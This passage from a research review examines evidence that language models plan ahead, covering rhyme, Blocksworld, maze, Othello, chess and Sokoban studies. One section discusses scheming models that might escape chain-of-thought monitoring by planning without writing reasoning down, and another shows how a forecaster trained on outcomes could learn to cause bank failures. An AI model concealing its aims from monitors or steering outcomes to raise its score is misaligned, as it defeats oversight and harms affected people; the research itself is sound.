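The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied a hidden state from one prompt to the other. When they copied the state at the line break at every layer, Gemma-3-27B rhymed with the other prompt's word 67 percent of the time, and no other model did so more than 7 percent of the time. When they copied the state at the last word instead, the largest model of each family rhymed with the other prompt's word between 75 and 85 percent of the time.

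A probe can find the rhyme at the line break even in models whose output does not depend on that information. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the choice of rhyme depends first on the hidden state at the last word and then, from around layer 30 of 62, on the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads. When they patched only the route through those heads, the model switched rhymes 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when they replaced the whole hidden state at the most effective layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

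Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, and the success rate at the most effective layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs. But Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma 3 27B. It also worked in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, and had little effect in the other models.

Maar and colleagues also prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break while it wrote the second line. It could still rhyme, and its lines still led up to the rhyme, though somewhat less well. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word of the first line. The model can use the line break but does not strictly need it. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that read from both positions accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four examples. These heads usually influenced the output only towards the end of the line.

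Ma and Rui's results are strong evidence that Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme before it writes the line. They don't show backward planning, because the prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers scored only the final rhyme.

### Prolepsis

Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer in its early layers, attention heads carry that commitment to the output, and no later layer corrects it, even when the answer is wrong. The study examines rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using cross-layer transcoders like those in the Claude study.

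In one experiment, Gemma's prompt was four lines of verse with the last word missing. The third line ended in "about" and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", at one position in the prompt at a time. Intervening at the final position raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, while intervening at any other position hardly changed it.

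This looks like the result from Claude, where an intervention also worked at only one position. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called the effective position the "planning site". Jacopin corrected this in July, explaining that it was the last token of the prompt and that changing the line break had no effect in these models. The next token would be "around", so the experiment doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning, and no words come between the intervention and "around" that could show backward planning. A feature that makes the model write "around" should work best immediately before that word, whether or not the model planned it.

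Jacopin also measured how the intervention changed attention from the output position to the altered position. The largest change in Gemma was in head 5 of layer 21, where the attention weight fell from 0.32 to 0.27. Jacopin concludes that this head and a few others carry the decision to the output. The measurement shows only that these heads respond to the intervention. Ma and Rui obtained stronger evidence by patching heads and observing the rhyme. The Gemma measurement also comes from a single prompt, and in Llama the most affected head varied by prompt.

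To test whether later layers could reverse the commitment, Jacopin injected a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25. The output did not change. The attention of the head in layer 21 did not change either, but the injection could not have affected it, because layer 21 runs before layer 23. Jacopin acknowledges that transformers may simply tend not to reverse strong predictions.

The same pattern appeared when Llama recalled facts. When Jacopin replaced the hidden states at the subject of a sentence, the answer changed in 22.5 percent of cases in the first four layers and in none of 596 cases in the last four. The answer may already have been fixed by then, or the necessary information about the subject may already have reached other positions. Either way, a model can recall a fact without choosing a later word and writing text that leads to it, so prolepsis alone is not a sign of planning.

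In the later *Planning or Improvisation?*, steering at the line break again left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin looked for plans using features that produce a particular rhyme word, so the method could miss a plan that the model represents in another way.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Did the later word change? | Did the words before it fit it better? |
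|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Hidden state at the end of the first line or question | Yes, in all models | Yes, by a test against chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen, grammar | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Features for the planned noun or number | Often, when steering in stories | Yes for "an" and "is", most reliably in larger models |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Features for the rhyme sound | About 40 percent of the time in the two largest | No clear improvement |
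| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Hidden state at the last word or line break | From the last word in most models, from the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Features at each position in the prompt | Only from the position just before the word | Not tested |

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen used only Qwen3, which is not strong at verse. In Maar and colleagues' tests of instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters rhymed slightly better than Qwen3 with 8 billion. Planning for rhyme may therefore look rarer in Qwen3 than in a Gemma model of the same size.

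A model can also plan in some cases and not in others. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on a poem task that Claude 3.5 Haiku had solved by planning. On short programming problems, Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

The researchers also differ on what counts as using a plan. Maar and colleagues count an effect from steering at the last word as forward planning, so they find it in every model they tested. Ma and Rui look for rhyme information that has moved to the line break and controls the rhyme from there, so they find it in only one model. Their measurements are compatible, since both studies found that the last word controls the rhyme in most models and that the line break also does so in Gemma 3 27B.

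Researchers still disagree about how well a line has to fit its ending. Maar and colleagues require the earlier words to favour the right rhyme by more than chance. Hanna and Ameisen require a line written under steering to make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line did. A model that adjusts one or two words near the end could pass the first test and fail the second.

Maar and colleagues are probably right that even small models word their lines slightly to suit the rhyme at the end. But calling this planning "universal" suggests more than a slight effect, much of which could come from remembering a sound and retrieving it late. The clearest backward planning in these models is grammatical, spans only a word or two, and works in some tasks but not others. All of the models are small or medium-sized, so these results don't show how much planning larger models do.

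### Unspoken planning and hidden aims

All four studies measured success by the text, checking which article the model wrote, whether its last word rhymed, or how probable a particular word became. No experiment varied the words' effects in the world, so a target in the text explains both the successes and the failures. In the hot-room example, a model might write "an open window" because it already represents "open" when it chooses the article. That would be backward planning, but not evidence that the model chose the words to get a window opened.

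Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but they recommend tracking this ability as models grow because it increased with model size. They are concerned about scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals. In earlier experiments, researchers induced models to scheme and caught them by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A model that could plan without writing anything down might escape this kind of monitoring.

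They also suggest that the training method could affect how much a model plans. Teacher forcing replaces a wrong "a" with the "an" from the training text, whereas on-policy training, in which a model learns from sequences it generates, would make the model continue from its own mistake. This could create more pressure to plan, including in models whose only targets are in the text.

Their concern is about a capability, unspoken planning, that could help a model conceal an aim if it had one. It would equally help a model with no hidden aim write better verse, so finding it is not evidence of a hidden aim. Failing to find it would not rule out such an aim either, since a model could pursue one through written reasoning that nobody checks, or through habits from training that need no planning at the time.

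Searching for a goal would also require a different starting point. Hanna and Ameisen traced their circuits back from a single word, such as "an", but a hidden goal may never show up in a single word. They propose first finding a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a broader act, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, and then tracing back from that act. If the model suggested opening a window, researchers would still have to find out whether it did so because such conversations usually contain that suggestion or because someone was likely to act on it.

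## Plans read out of models solving Blocksworld and other written puzzles

In the rhyme and grammar studies, the planned item was always a word, a number or a sound. A block-stacking puzzle seems different because its goal is an arrangement of blocks, and the solver has to choose moves based on the arrangement they lead to. If studying written text could reveal a plan aimed at a state of affairs, such a puzzle would be a good place to look.

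Blocksworld is a standard test in automated planning. The solver has to rearrange piles of blocks on a table into a given set of piles, moving one block at a time. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it.

### Reading the sixth step at the first

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked in *Unlocking the Future* whether a model about to write one move already represents the moves after it. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on written puzzles with optimal solutions. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps, and the model only fills in blanks. For example, given "step 1: pick-up", it names the block. The text always contains the correct answers to earlier steps, so one mistake doesn't lead to another. On the hardest puzzles, with six blocks and six steps, Llama-2 completed 61 percent of the plans without an error and Vicuna 63 percent.

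Men and colleagues then took 400 of the hardest puzzles the models had solved and trained probes to predict the answers at later steps. In Llama-2, a linear probe at step 1 predicted the answer to step 6 with an accuracy of 0.51, and probes at later steps predicted it better. They conclude that the models encode a few short-term future decisions when they plan successfully.

The paper's abstract places future decisions in the middle and upper layers, but its list of contributions places their "enrichment" in the early layers. These statements may be compatible, since probe accuracy rises gradually through the layers. The early layers could assemble information that is easiest to read in the higher layers.

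The 0.51 is also imprecise. Its standard error is nearly 0.06, because the test set was one fifth of the 400 puzzles, or about 80. It is also a maximum, apparently taken across layers, and choosing the maximum tends to make such figures too high.

### What the goal text gives away

One puzzle in the paper shows how much a probe could learn from the prompt. The puzzle starts with a black block, a green block, a tower with white on gray on red on blue, and an empty place. The goal is to have gray on black, red on blue, and green and white each by themselves.

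| Step | Answer | How the prompt reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up … | white | It is on top of the only pile that has to be taken apart |
| 2. Stack white on top of … | table | The goal lists white by itself |
| 3. Pick up … | gray | It is the only other block out of place |
| 4. Stack gray on top of … | black | The goal contains the words "gray on black" |

Someone who had never solved such a puzzle could fill in steps 2 and 4 by looking up the block in the goal. Steps 1 and 3 require only a little comparison of the two arrangements.

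The last step of any puzzle is especially easy to guess. Step 6 leaves the blocks in the goal arrangement, so the last block to move must be at the top of a pile in the goal, and the goal text states what is under it. The puzzles have at most four piles, so picking a top block at random and naming the block beneath it would give the right answer to step 6 at least a quarter of the time, compared with about one time in six for a random colour. Ruling out piles that look the same at the start and the end would raise the score further. In the printed example, this eliminates green, and red is already on blue. That leaves white and gray, and white is on top of gray and has to move first, so gray moves last.

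So an accuracy of 0.51 is well above that of picking a colour at random, but we don't know how far it exceeds that of a good guess from the prompt. Men and colleagues report no baseline for the probe and no control task of the sort Hewitt and Liang proposed. They did compare linear and nonlinear probes, which gave similar trends, but both could be decoding the goal. A suitable baseline would be a small classifier given only the starting piles and the goal. Another would be the same probe on Llama-2 before fine-tuning. If the probe did equally well on that model, its accuracy could hardly come from a planning ability the model learned from the puzzles.

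Other researchers have run baselines of this kind. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, comparing probes on the network's internal state with probes that saw only the raw game screen. The probes on the internal state predicted future actions only slightly better. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used small worlds described in text to test whether probes could identify the continuation of a route that a language model had not chosen. The probe was right about both worlds in a matched pair only 2 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline given the text and the model's choice.

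Sion then designed pairs of worlds in which the simpler clues were identical and only the correct answer changed. A decoder relying on those clues alone must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right in at most half of them. The probe on the model's hidden states scored 52.1 percent, which is not reliably better than half. Sion allows that the model may still have represented something about the other route, which a different probe might have found. The design would suit Blocksworld well. Researchers could write pairs of puzzles with the same goal but different starting piles, chosen so that the last step differs. A probe that relied only on the goal would fail on one puzzle in each pair.

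Testing probes on puzzles the models got wrong would also help, because Men and colleagues used only solved cases, where the correct answer and the model's later answer were always the same. If a probe at step 1 predicted a mistake the model made at step 6, inferring the correct solution from the goal would not explain the probe's success.

### Hiding the earlier moves

Men and colleagues also looked for causal evidence. They reduced the model's access to the blocks named in earlier steps by setting the attention keys at those words to zero in every layer. They then made one step visible again and measured how much the probability of the correct next answer increased. In Vicuna, making only step 2 visible raised the probability of the correct answer at step 6 by 0.24. Step 3 had the largest effect on step 5, at 0.46. The researchers argue that a greedy model, one that computes only the next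 move, would not benefit from earlier steps in this way, and that the result causally supports look-ahead planning.

But a greedy model needs the earlier moves as well. The prompt gives only the starting piles, so the model has to work out where the blocks are now from the moves already made. In the printed example, a model that couldn't see steps 1 and 2 would likely pick up white again at step 3. The strong effect of step 3 on step 5 fits this explanation, because the model names a block to pick up at both steps and has to avoid repeating itself.

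The method also can't separate a record of a move from a plan stored at the same place. Suppose the hidden state at the word "white" in step 1 did contain a plan to put gray on black. Hiding that position would remove both the plan and the fact that white had moved, and making it visible would restore both. (A key of zero doesn't hide a position completely either. It gives a neutral match, so some of the content can still get through.)

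To test for a stored plan, researchers would have to keep the written moves the same and change only the model's representation of a future move. For example, they could patch in a hidden state from a puzzle with the same first steps but a different ending, and see whether the model's later answer changed. The rhyme studies did roughly this when they replaced "rabbit" with "green".

Another result from Men and colleagues counts against a stored plan. They traced which parts of the prompt influenced each answer and found that the goal and the most recent moves were prominent at all six steps. The model seems to return to the goal for each answer. It might be checking a plan it already had, but looking up the next move would produce the same pattern.

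### Reading several moves ahead in a maze

The most careful plan probe since then comes from Arghal and colleagues, whose maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B also produced the detours towards a useless key. They trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its hidden states at three tokens, taken either just before the model began its written reasoning or just after it finished. The decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so it could not use its guess at one move to work out the next.

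The decoder predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time from hidden states taken after reasoning, compared with 42 percent from those taken before. For longer sequences, it was more accurate with the states from before reasoning, predicting all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases and all of the next seven in 3.8 percent. If the decoder had been solving the maze itself, a larger decoder should have done better throughout, but it did not.

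These figures are far above the baseline of random guessing among four directions, which would get five moves right 0.1 percent of the time ($0.25^5$). But moves in a maze are not independent. In an open grid, a path to the exit needs at most two directions, so a guesser who knew those two would get five moves right about 3 percent of the time ($0.5^5$). The decoder is still about twice as accurate as that guesser, compared with about seventy times as accurate as the random baseline. After reasoning, it may also be picking up a route that the model has already written down.

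Arghal and colleagues patched activations one layer at a time at the positions they had probed, and the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they patched all layers together, and only at the tokens that spelled out the maze or the token just before the move. As with the fox in the children's story, information that a probe could read at one position had little detectable effect from that position.

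### How far ahead, and along how many paths

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure lookahead without a probe that predicts particular answers. They compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, then measured how much the code for one group tells about the code for another. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

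where $a$ and $b$ are the codes and the probabilities come from counting how often the codes occur together. If the two groups are unrelated, the result is zero. They compared the model's processing of a prompt with its state just before it chose each later token, and divided every result by the largest one in the same experiment.

Researchers trained small transformers on two kinds of text. The first was a grammar task, in which the model continues a sentence according to fixed artificial rules. The second was a path-finding puzzle, which lists the connections of a network in random order and asks for a path from a start to a goal. In the grammar task, the information that the model's processing shared with later tokens fell to about one fifth of its initial value by the tenth later token. In the path task it stayed high, and on short paths the model's processing of the prompt carried more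 information about the second point along the way than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task. But the two tasks also differ in how far the prompt determines the answer. An artificial grammar allows many continuations, so much of a sentence depends on choices that are made after the prompt ends and could not be read from the model in advance. The path puzzle has only two correct answers, and both follow from the prompt. The measure would therefore fall faster for the grammar even if the model processed both kinds of text in the same way. They warn against treating the measure's values as an absolute score for planning, and rely on comparisons within each setting. One of these, between the two points on a short path, is better evidence for looking ahead than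 the difference between the tasks.

They also asked whether a model represents correct answers that it does not give. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy, which shared no intermediate points. For the puzzles the model solved, they compared how much information its processing of the prompt carried about the unused correct path and about the decoy. On short paths, the standard model carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused path as about the decoy. On longer paths, where it solved only 60 percent of the puzzles, the ratio was 1.45. A model trained to predict several tokens at once solved 85 percent of the longer puzzles and had a ratio of 1.82.

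The decoy makes this result better controlled than the Blocksworld probe. It suggests that the model distinguishes paths that reach the goal from a path that doesn't. But if the answers in training could be either of the correct paths, ordinary prediction requires representing both, because a good predictor has to give some probability to each. Representing both therefore doesn't show that the model considers its options before choosing one, as a person planning a journey would.

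### How well newer models do

Llama-2 and Vicuna, both from 2023, could solve only small puzzles. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested later models on 45 new Blocksworld problems, with up to 477 blocks and solutions that could exceed 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 21, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 29. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39, although Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised puzzle as Blocksworld.

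These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so much of their planning is visible in the text. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacks all the blocks onto the table and then builds the goal arrangement. This method solves any Blocksworld puzzle without a search through possible sequences of moves, though it can take more moves than necessary.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest solution. They used puzzles in which each tower contains at most one block that belongs in the goal. The shortest plan then has length

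$$C = \sum_{b} 2\,d(b) + 2(n-1)$$

where $n$ is the number of goal blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$. Each covering block takes two steps to remove, and each goal block after the first takes two to place. Gemini found optimal plans for some puzzles with over 100 goal blocks, whereas the conventional planners they tried failed at around 25.

The formula also shows why these puzzles may need little search, since it is always best to clear each goal block and then stack them in order. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, that method was no longer enough. Gemini still solved about 58 percent of the puzzles, but the share it solved optimally fell from 21 to 10 percent. The researchers infer that the model has learned the best strategy for the simple case and uses a less efficient one when that fails. This looks more like Hubinger and colleagues'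 rules of thumb than a general search, though a model with good rules of thumb is still a capable planner.

The results make it likely that language models can plan in written puzzles. They also make the 2024 probes a poor guide to current models, because those probes examined small models that had to answer immediately. But better performance at Blocksworld doesn't show what purpose a model's moves serve.

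### Tracking a board without trying to win

Solving these puzzles requires a world model, which is some representation of where things are. It does not show that the model also has a world target, which would be a goal of having things somewhere else. The clearest case comes from the board game Othello, where a model has a world model but no reason to have a world target.

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. A move can flip some of the opponent's tiles, and the player with more tiles at the end wins. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on lists of moves, with one token for each square played, and is never given the board's state. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary of the original research, it still develops a representation of that state, which influences its predictions.

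In the version that Rofin and colleagues trained, the games consisted of random legal moves, so a model that predicted good moves more often than bad ones would have had a higher loss. OthelloGPT therefore uses its internal representation of the board to work out which moves are legal. It represents the game in detail, but its training didn't reward it for bringing about one position over another.

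Rofin and colleagues also found that linear probes were less accurate at reading squares that did not affect which moves were legal next at that point in the game than squares that did. The difference grew in deeper layers. The squares that did not affect legal moves got no measurable training signal from predicting the next move, but they got some through pre-caching and circuit sharing, which explains why probes could still read them better than chance.

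We would expect this pattern from a model trained to predict the record. A player who cared about winning would have a reason to follow every tile, because each one counts towards the final score. The evidence is indirect, since a model's representations can be incomplete for many reasons, but it suggests that even the contents of a world model depend on what the model needs to predict the next token.

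In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the open model Gemma 2 9B on different kinds of Blocksworld move sequences. Some were optimal plans from a planning program. Others were random walks, in which the researchers made random legal moves and then labelled the blocks' final arrangement as the "goal".

Probes could tell legal from illegal moves almost perfectly in every version. The models trained on random walks gave every legal move a higher probability than every illegal one in 80 percent of test puzzles, compared with 9 percent for models trained on optimal plans. On puzzles with six to ten blocks, more than they had seen in training, the probes still worked. But the models trained on plain random walks reached none of the goals, although between half and three quarters of their plans contained only legal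 moves. The models trained on optimal plans reached 59 percent of the goals with six blocks and 6 percent with ten.

So a model can represent what is possible in a puzzle without being able to reach a particular goal. This doesn't show that the more successful models had a target outside the text, but it means that finding legal moves or block positions in a model's hidden states is not evidence of an aim.

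Causal evidence about how a model represents moves has the same limitation. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B. The model solves 96 percent of four-block puzzles, but only about a third when unrelated words replace the usual ones, such as "attack" for "pick up". As it reasons about these altered puzzles, its representation of "attack" becomes more similar to its representations of other words substituted for "pick up". When the researchers extracted these later representations and added them early in the reasoning, accuracy rose to as much as 43 percent. This is good evidence that the model uses its understanding of the moves, but it doesn't show why the model is solving the puzzle.

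### A goal that is a state

Blocksworld is still better evidence of planning over outcomes than rhyme is. The goal "gray on black" describes how the blocks should stand, and many sequences of moves usually lead there. A model that solves new puzzles can't rely on remembered answers, so it has to represent the current arrangement, work out how a move would change it, and prefer moves that bring the goal closer. These look like the three parts of a world target.

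Unlike a model planning a rhyme, a model that did all this would be planning over states as well as words. But the states belong to a situation that exists only in the prompt. When Llama-2 writes "black" after "stack gray on-top-of", no block moves. A person solving a chess problem in a newspaper also plans over positions, and however good the plan is, it has no effect on a game.

Solving a written puzzle differs from achieving an outcome in the world in how one checks for success. Let $x$ be the prompt, $w$ the moves that the model writes, and $V(x, w)$ equal to 1 if the moves are legal and end in the goal arrangement. A program can calculate $V$ from the text alone, and both Bohnet and colleagues and Corrêa and colleagues used such a program to score their models. Having $V = 1$ is a property of the text, as rhyming with "grab it" is, though it is harder to achieve. Whether "please open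 the window" succeeds also depends on the reader, so no program could determine it from the transcript.

In Men and colleagues' experiment, the correct plan is also the expected text. They trained the models on optimal plans and tested them on puzzles with only one optimal plan, $w^*$. A model would write $w^*$ if it chose moves to get the blocks into the goal arrangement by the shortest route, or if it had learned what usually follows such a prompt, so correct answers support both descriptions equally.

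The second description can explain the success of models trained on random walks. Nobody chose the moves in those sequences to reach a goal, because there was no goal until the sequence ended. The models still reached the stated goal in 97 percent of new puzzles with three to five blocks. They had learned which moves tend to appear in records that name a given end point, and writing those moves leads to it. Such a model may do some search internally, but its training data contained no example of anyone pursuing a goal.

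Adding real blocks would not settle whether the model aims at an outcome in the world. If someone connected the model to a robot arm, the same computation would move real blocks into the goal arrangement, but it would seem odd to say that the connection had given the model an aim. The moves would have a physical effect without showing that the model had selected them for it. If the arm dropped the gray block, a model aiming at the real arrangement would have a reason to pick it up again, whereas a model completing the expected plan would go on to the next step. Fill-in-the-blank puzzles can't distinguish these models, because the text always records that the last move worked.

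## Networks trained on the results of their own actions

When a language model trains on recorded text, its output can't change the text that follows, so the loss doesn't reward a word for its effects. On-policy training adds that reward by having the model write its own sequences, scoring the results, and making each sequence more or less likely according to its score. Developers now also train language models this way, often on tasks in which the model's output runs programs or sends messages.

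### How a result reinforces the words that led to it

Let $x$ be a prompt, $w$ a sequence of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ that the model might write, and $\pi_\theta(w \mid x)$ the probability that it writes them. If $R(x,w)$ is the score for the result, the average score is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_w \pi_\theta(w \mid x)\, R(x,w)$$

Changing the weights $\theta$ changes how often the model writes each sequence, but not the score that sequence earns. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

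$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(x,w) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}) \Big]$$

This is the policy gradient (a "policy" is a rule that picks actions). The sum inside the brackets is the same one that teacher forcing uses to make recorded tokens more likely. Here the tokens come from the model, and the result determines how strongly training reinforces them. The result applies to every token, so a good result at the end also reinforces the first token. Most algorithms subtract an average score first, which makes sequences with below-average results less likely.

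Suppose the model in the hot room writes "please open the window" with probability $q$ and "what a warm evening" the rest of the time. The window ends up open 70 percent of the time after the first sentence and 10 percent after the second. If an open window scores 1 and a shut one 0, the expected score is $J = 0.7q + 0.1(1-q)$. This rises with $q$, so training pushes $q$ towards 1, regardless of how common each sentence is in recorded text.

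On-policy training doesn't always involve the world. The verbalizer in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders learns from descriptions it writes itself, but its score depends only on the description and the hidden state. A program that checks written Blocksworld solutions could also supply a score without involving the world.

Training can also reinforce effective words when the model doesn't predict their effects. A model could acquire the habit of asking for windows to be opened in hot rooms, and training would reinforce that habit as strongly as it would a request based on prediction. A model that could predict the effect of each sentence would score higher on average when no fixed habit works well, for example because some listeners can't reach the latch and some windows are already open. On-policy training therefore makes a world target useful, but a model can score well without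 one.

### Forecasts that come true because someone published them

An older worry is that a system built only to make forecasts might learn to make them come true. Suppose a widely read system forecasts whether shaky banks will fail. In records from before it existed, 10 percent of such banks failed. Publishing a forecast of survival changes nothing, so that forecast is right 90 percent of the time. But when the system publishes a forecast of failure, depositors withdraw their money, and 95 percent of those banks then fail.

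Training on the old records favours forecasting survival. Suppose instead that training scores the system on what happens after each of its own forecasts, and let $q$ be the probability that it forecasts failure. Its average accuracy is $0.95q + 0.90(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Policy gradient updates would train it to forecast failure every time, which would make it slightly more accurate and cause most of the banks to fail.

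Training rewards forecasts that improve their own scores by changing the outcome only under certain conditions. The forecast has to reach people who can affect the outcome, and the score has to come from the outcome that follows. Training also has to include forecasts of success and of failure in similar cases, or the better score for forecasting failure can't shape the network. The update has to credit the forecast with the change it caused. If a forecast makes only later forecasts easier, the score has to include those later forecasts.

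The last condition often fails in practice. Developers might collect outcomes after publication, add them to the records and train the next version to match them. This training treats the outcomes as fixed. If the previous version had forecast failure, the new records would be full of failed banks, and the next version would learn to forecast failure too. The forecast would keep coming true even though training had never rewarded the system for preferring it.

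### A chess network that looks two moves ahead

Games are a useful comparison because researchers know the exact state of the game and the effect of each action. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token, and it computes its move in a single pass.

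The researchers kept about 22,500 of 900,000 online chess puzzles, choosing those that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The researchers wanted to know whether the network already represents the third move when it chooses the first.

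They made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they used activation patching to copy one square's hidden state from the altered board into a run on the original. Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

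The network also seems to compute what the third move would achieve. Some of its attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece, such as the rook. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from reading that move's destination square, which hides what the piece could do from there. In 60 percent of puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

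A probe predicted the third move correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is much stronger evidence than the Blocksworld probes provided. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. They also chose puzzles that make lookahead likely. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors override lookahead in a chess-playing network, so a network that can look ahead may not always use lookahead to choose its move.

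This version of Leela learned by supervised learning from games in which an earlier version had searched for good moves, rather than from the results of its own moves. Jenner and colleagues consider this similar to training a network alongside a search, because that network also learns to match the search's output. The difference matters for language models, though. Leela acquired lookahead by learning to predict the choices of a system that looked ahead, and a language model similarly learns from text by people who often chose their words for their effects. It is also uncertain whether Leela selects a move because it wins or because the earlier version's search would have favoured it, since the winning move in a solved puzzle presumably meets both criteria.

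### A network that pushes boxes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, examines a network that learned by acting. It played Sokoban, in which a player moves around an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network trained on 250 million steps of play, without a separate program to simulate the game.

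Bush and colleagues say that a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The second prediction concerns an effect on the boxes as well as an action. Probes on the network's internal state predicted both directions far better than probes given only the raw game screen.

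The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate. In some examples, a plan first followed a blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, but the evidence for this comes from selected examples.

The strongest evidence comes from editing the plans. The researchers built levels in which either the player or a box could take a short route or a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the player's route, the network solved 90 to 99 percent of levels by the long route, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent when they added random vectors of similar size.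 When they edited the box's route, it did so in 56 to 81 percent of levels, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random vectors.

These edits show that the represented plan guides the network's actions over many steps. They don't show why the network normally chooses the short route, because the researchers installed the worse plan and suppressed the better one at every step. Injecting "green" into Claude's couplet had the same limitation.

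| Part of a world target | Leela | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Represents a state to be reached | Represents a later winning move; whether winning is the target is unclear | Represents where it will push each box |
| Predicts how actions affect that state | Uses information about what a piece could do after a later move | Represents the pushes that lead boxes to targets |
| Selects actions by their predicted effect | Hiding the later move's consequences weakens the first move, but no test compared alternatives | Edited plans change the route, but only examples show it rejecting bad plans |

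The "world" in both cases is a small game with fixed rules, but these studies still set a useful standard. A comparable study of a language model would find a representation of what the model's words will do, edit it, and show that the edit makes the model choose different words.

### Reading concepts that a model has not written

The closest studies so far come from Anthropic, whose Claude models also go through reinforcement learning. In July 2026, its researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens. This method turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

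A small change to a hidden state spreads through later layers and, by attention, to later positions. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in the final hidden state changes in response. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged these matrices over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{p,\; s \le r} \; \frac{\partial z_r}{\partial h_\ell(s)}$$

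Here $p$ runs over the prompts, $h_\ell(s)$ is the hidden state at position $s$, and $z_r$ is the final hidden state at position $r \geq s$.

To read a hidden state $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own output step, with $W_U$ as the matrix that gives each token a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Averaging over many contexts helps separate a model's general tendency to bring up a concept from what it is writing at the moment. The method also gives each token its own vector, so researchers can remove a concept from a hidden state or swap it for another.

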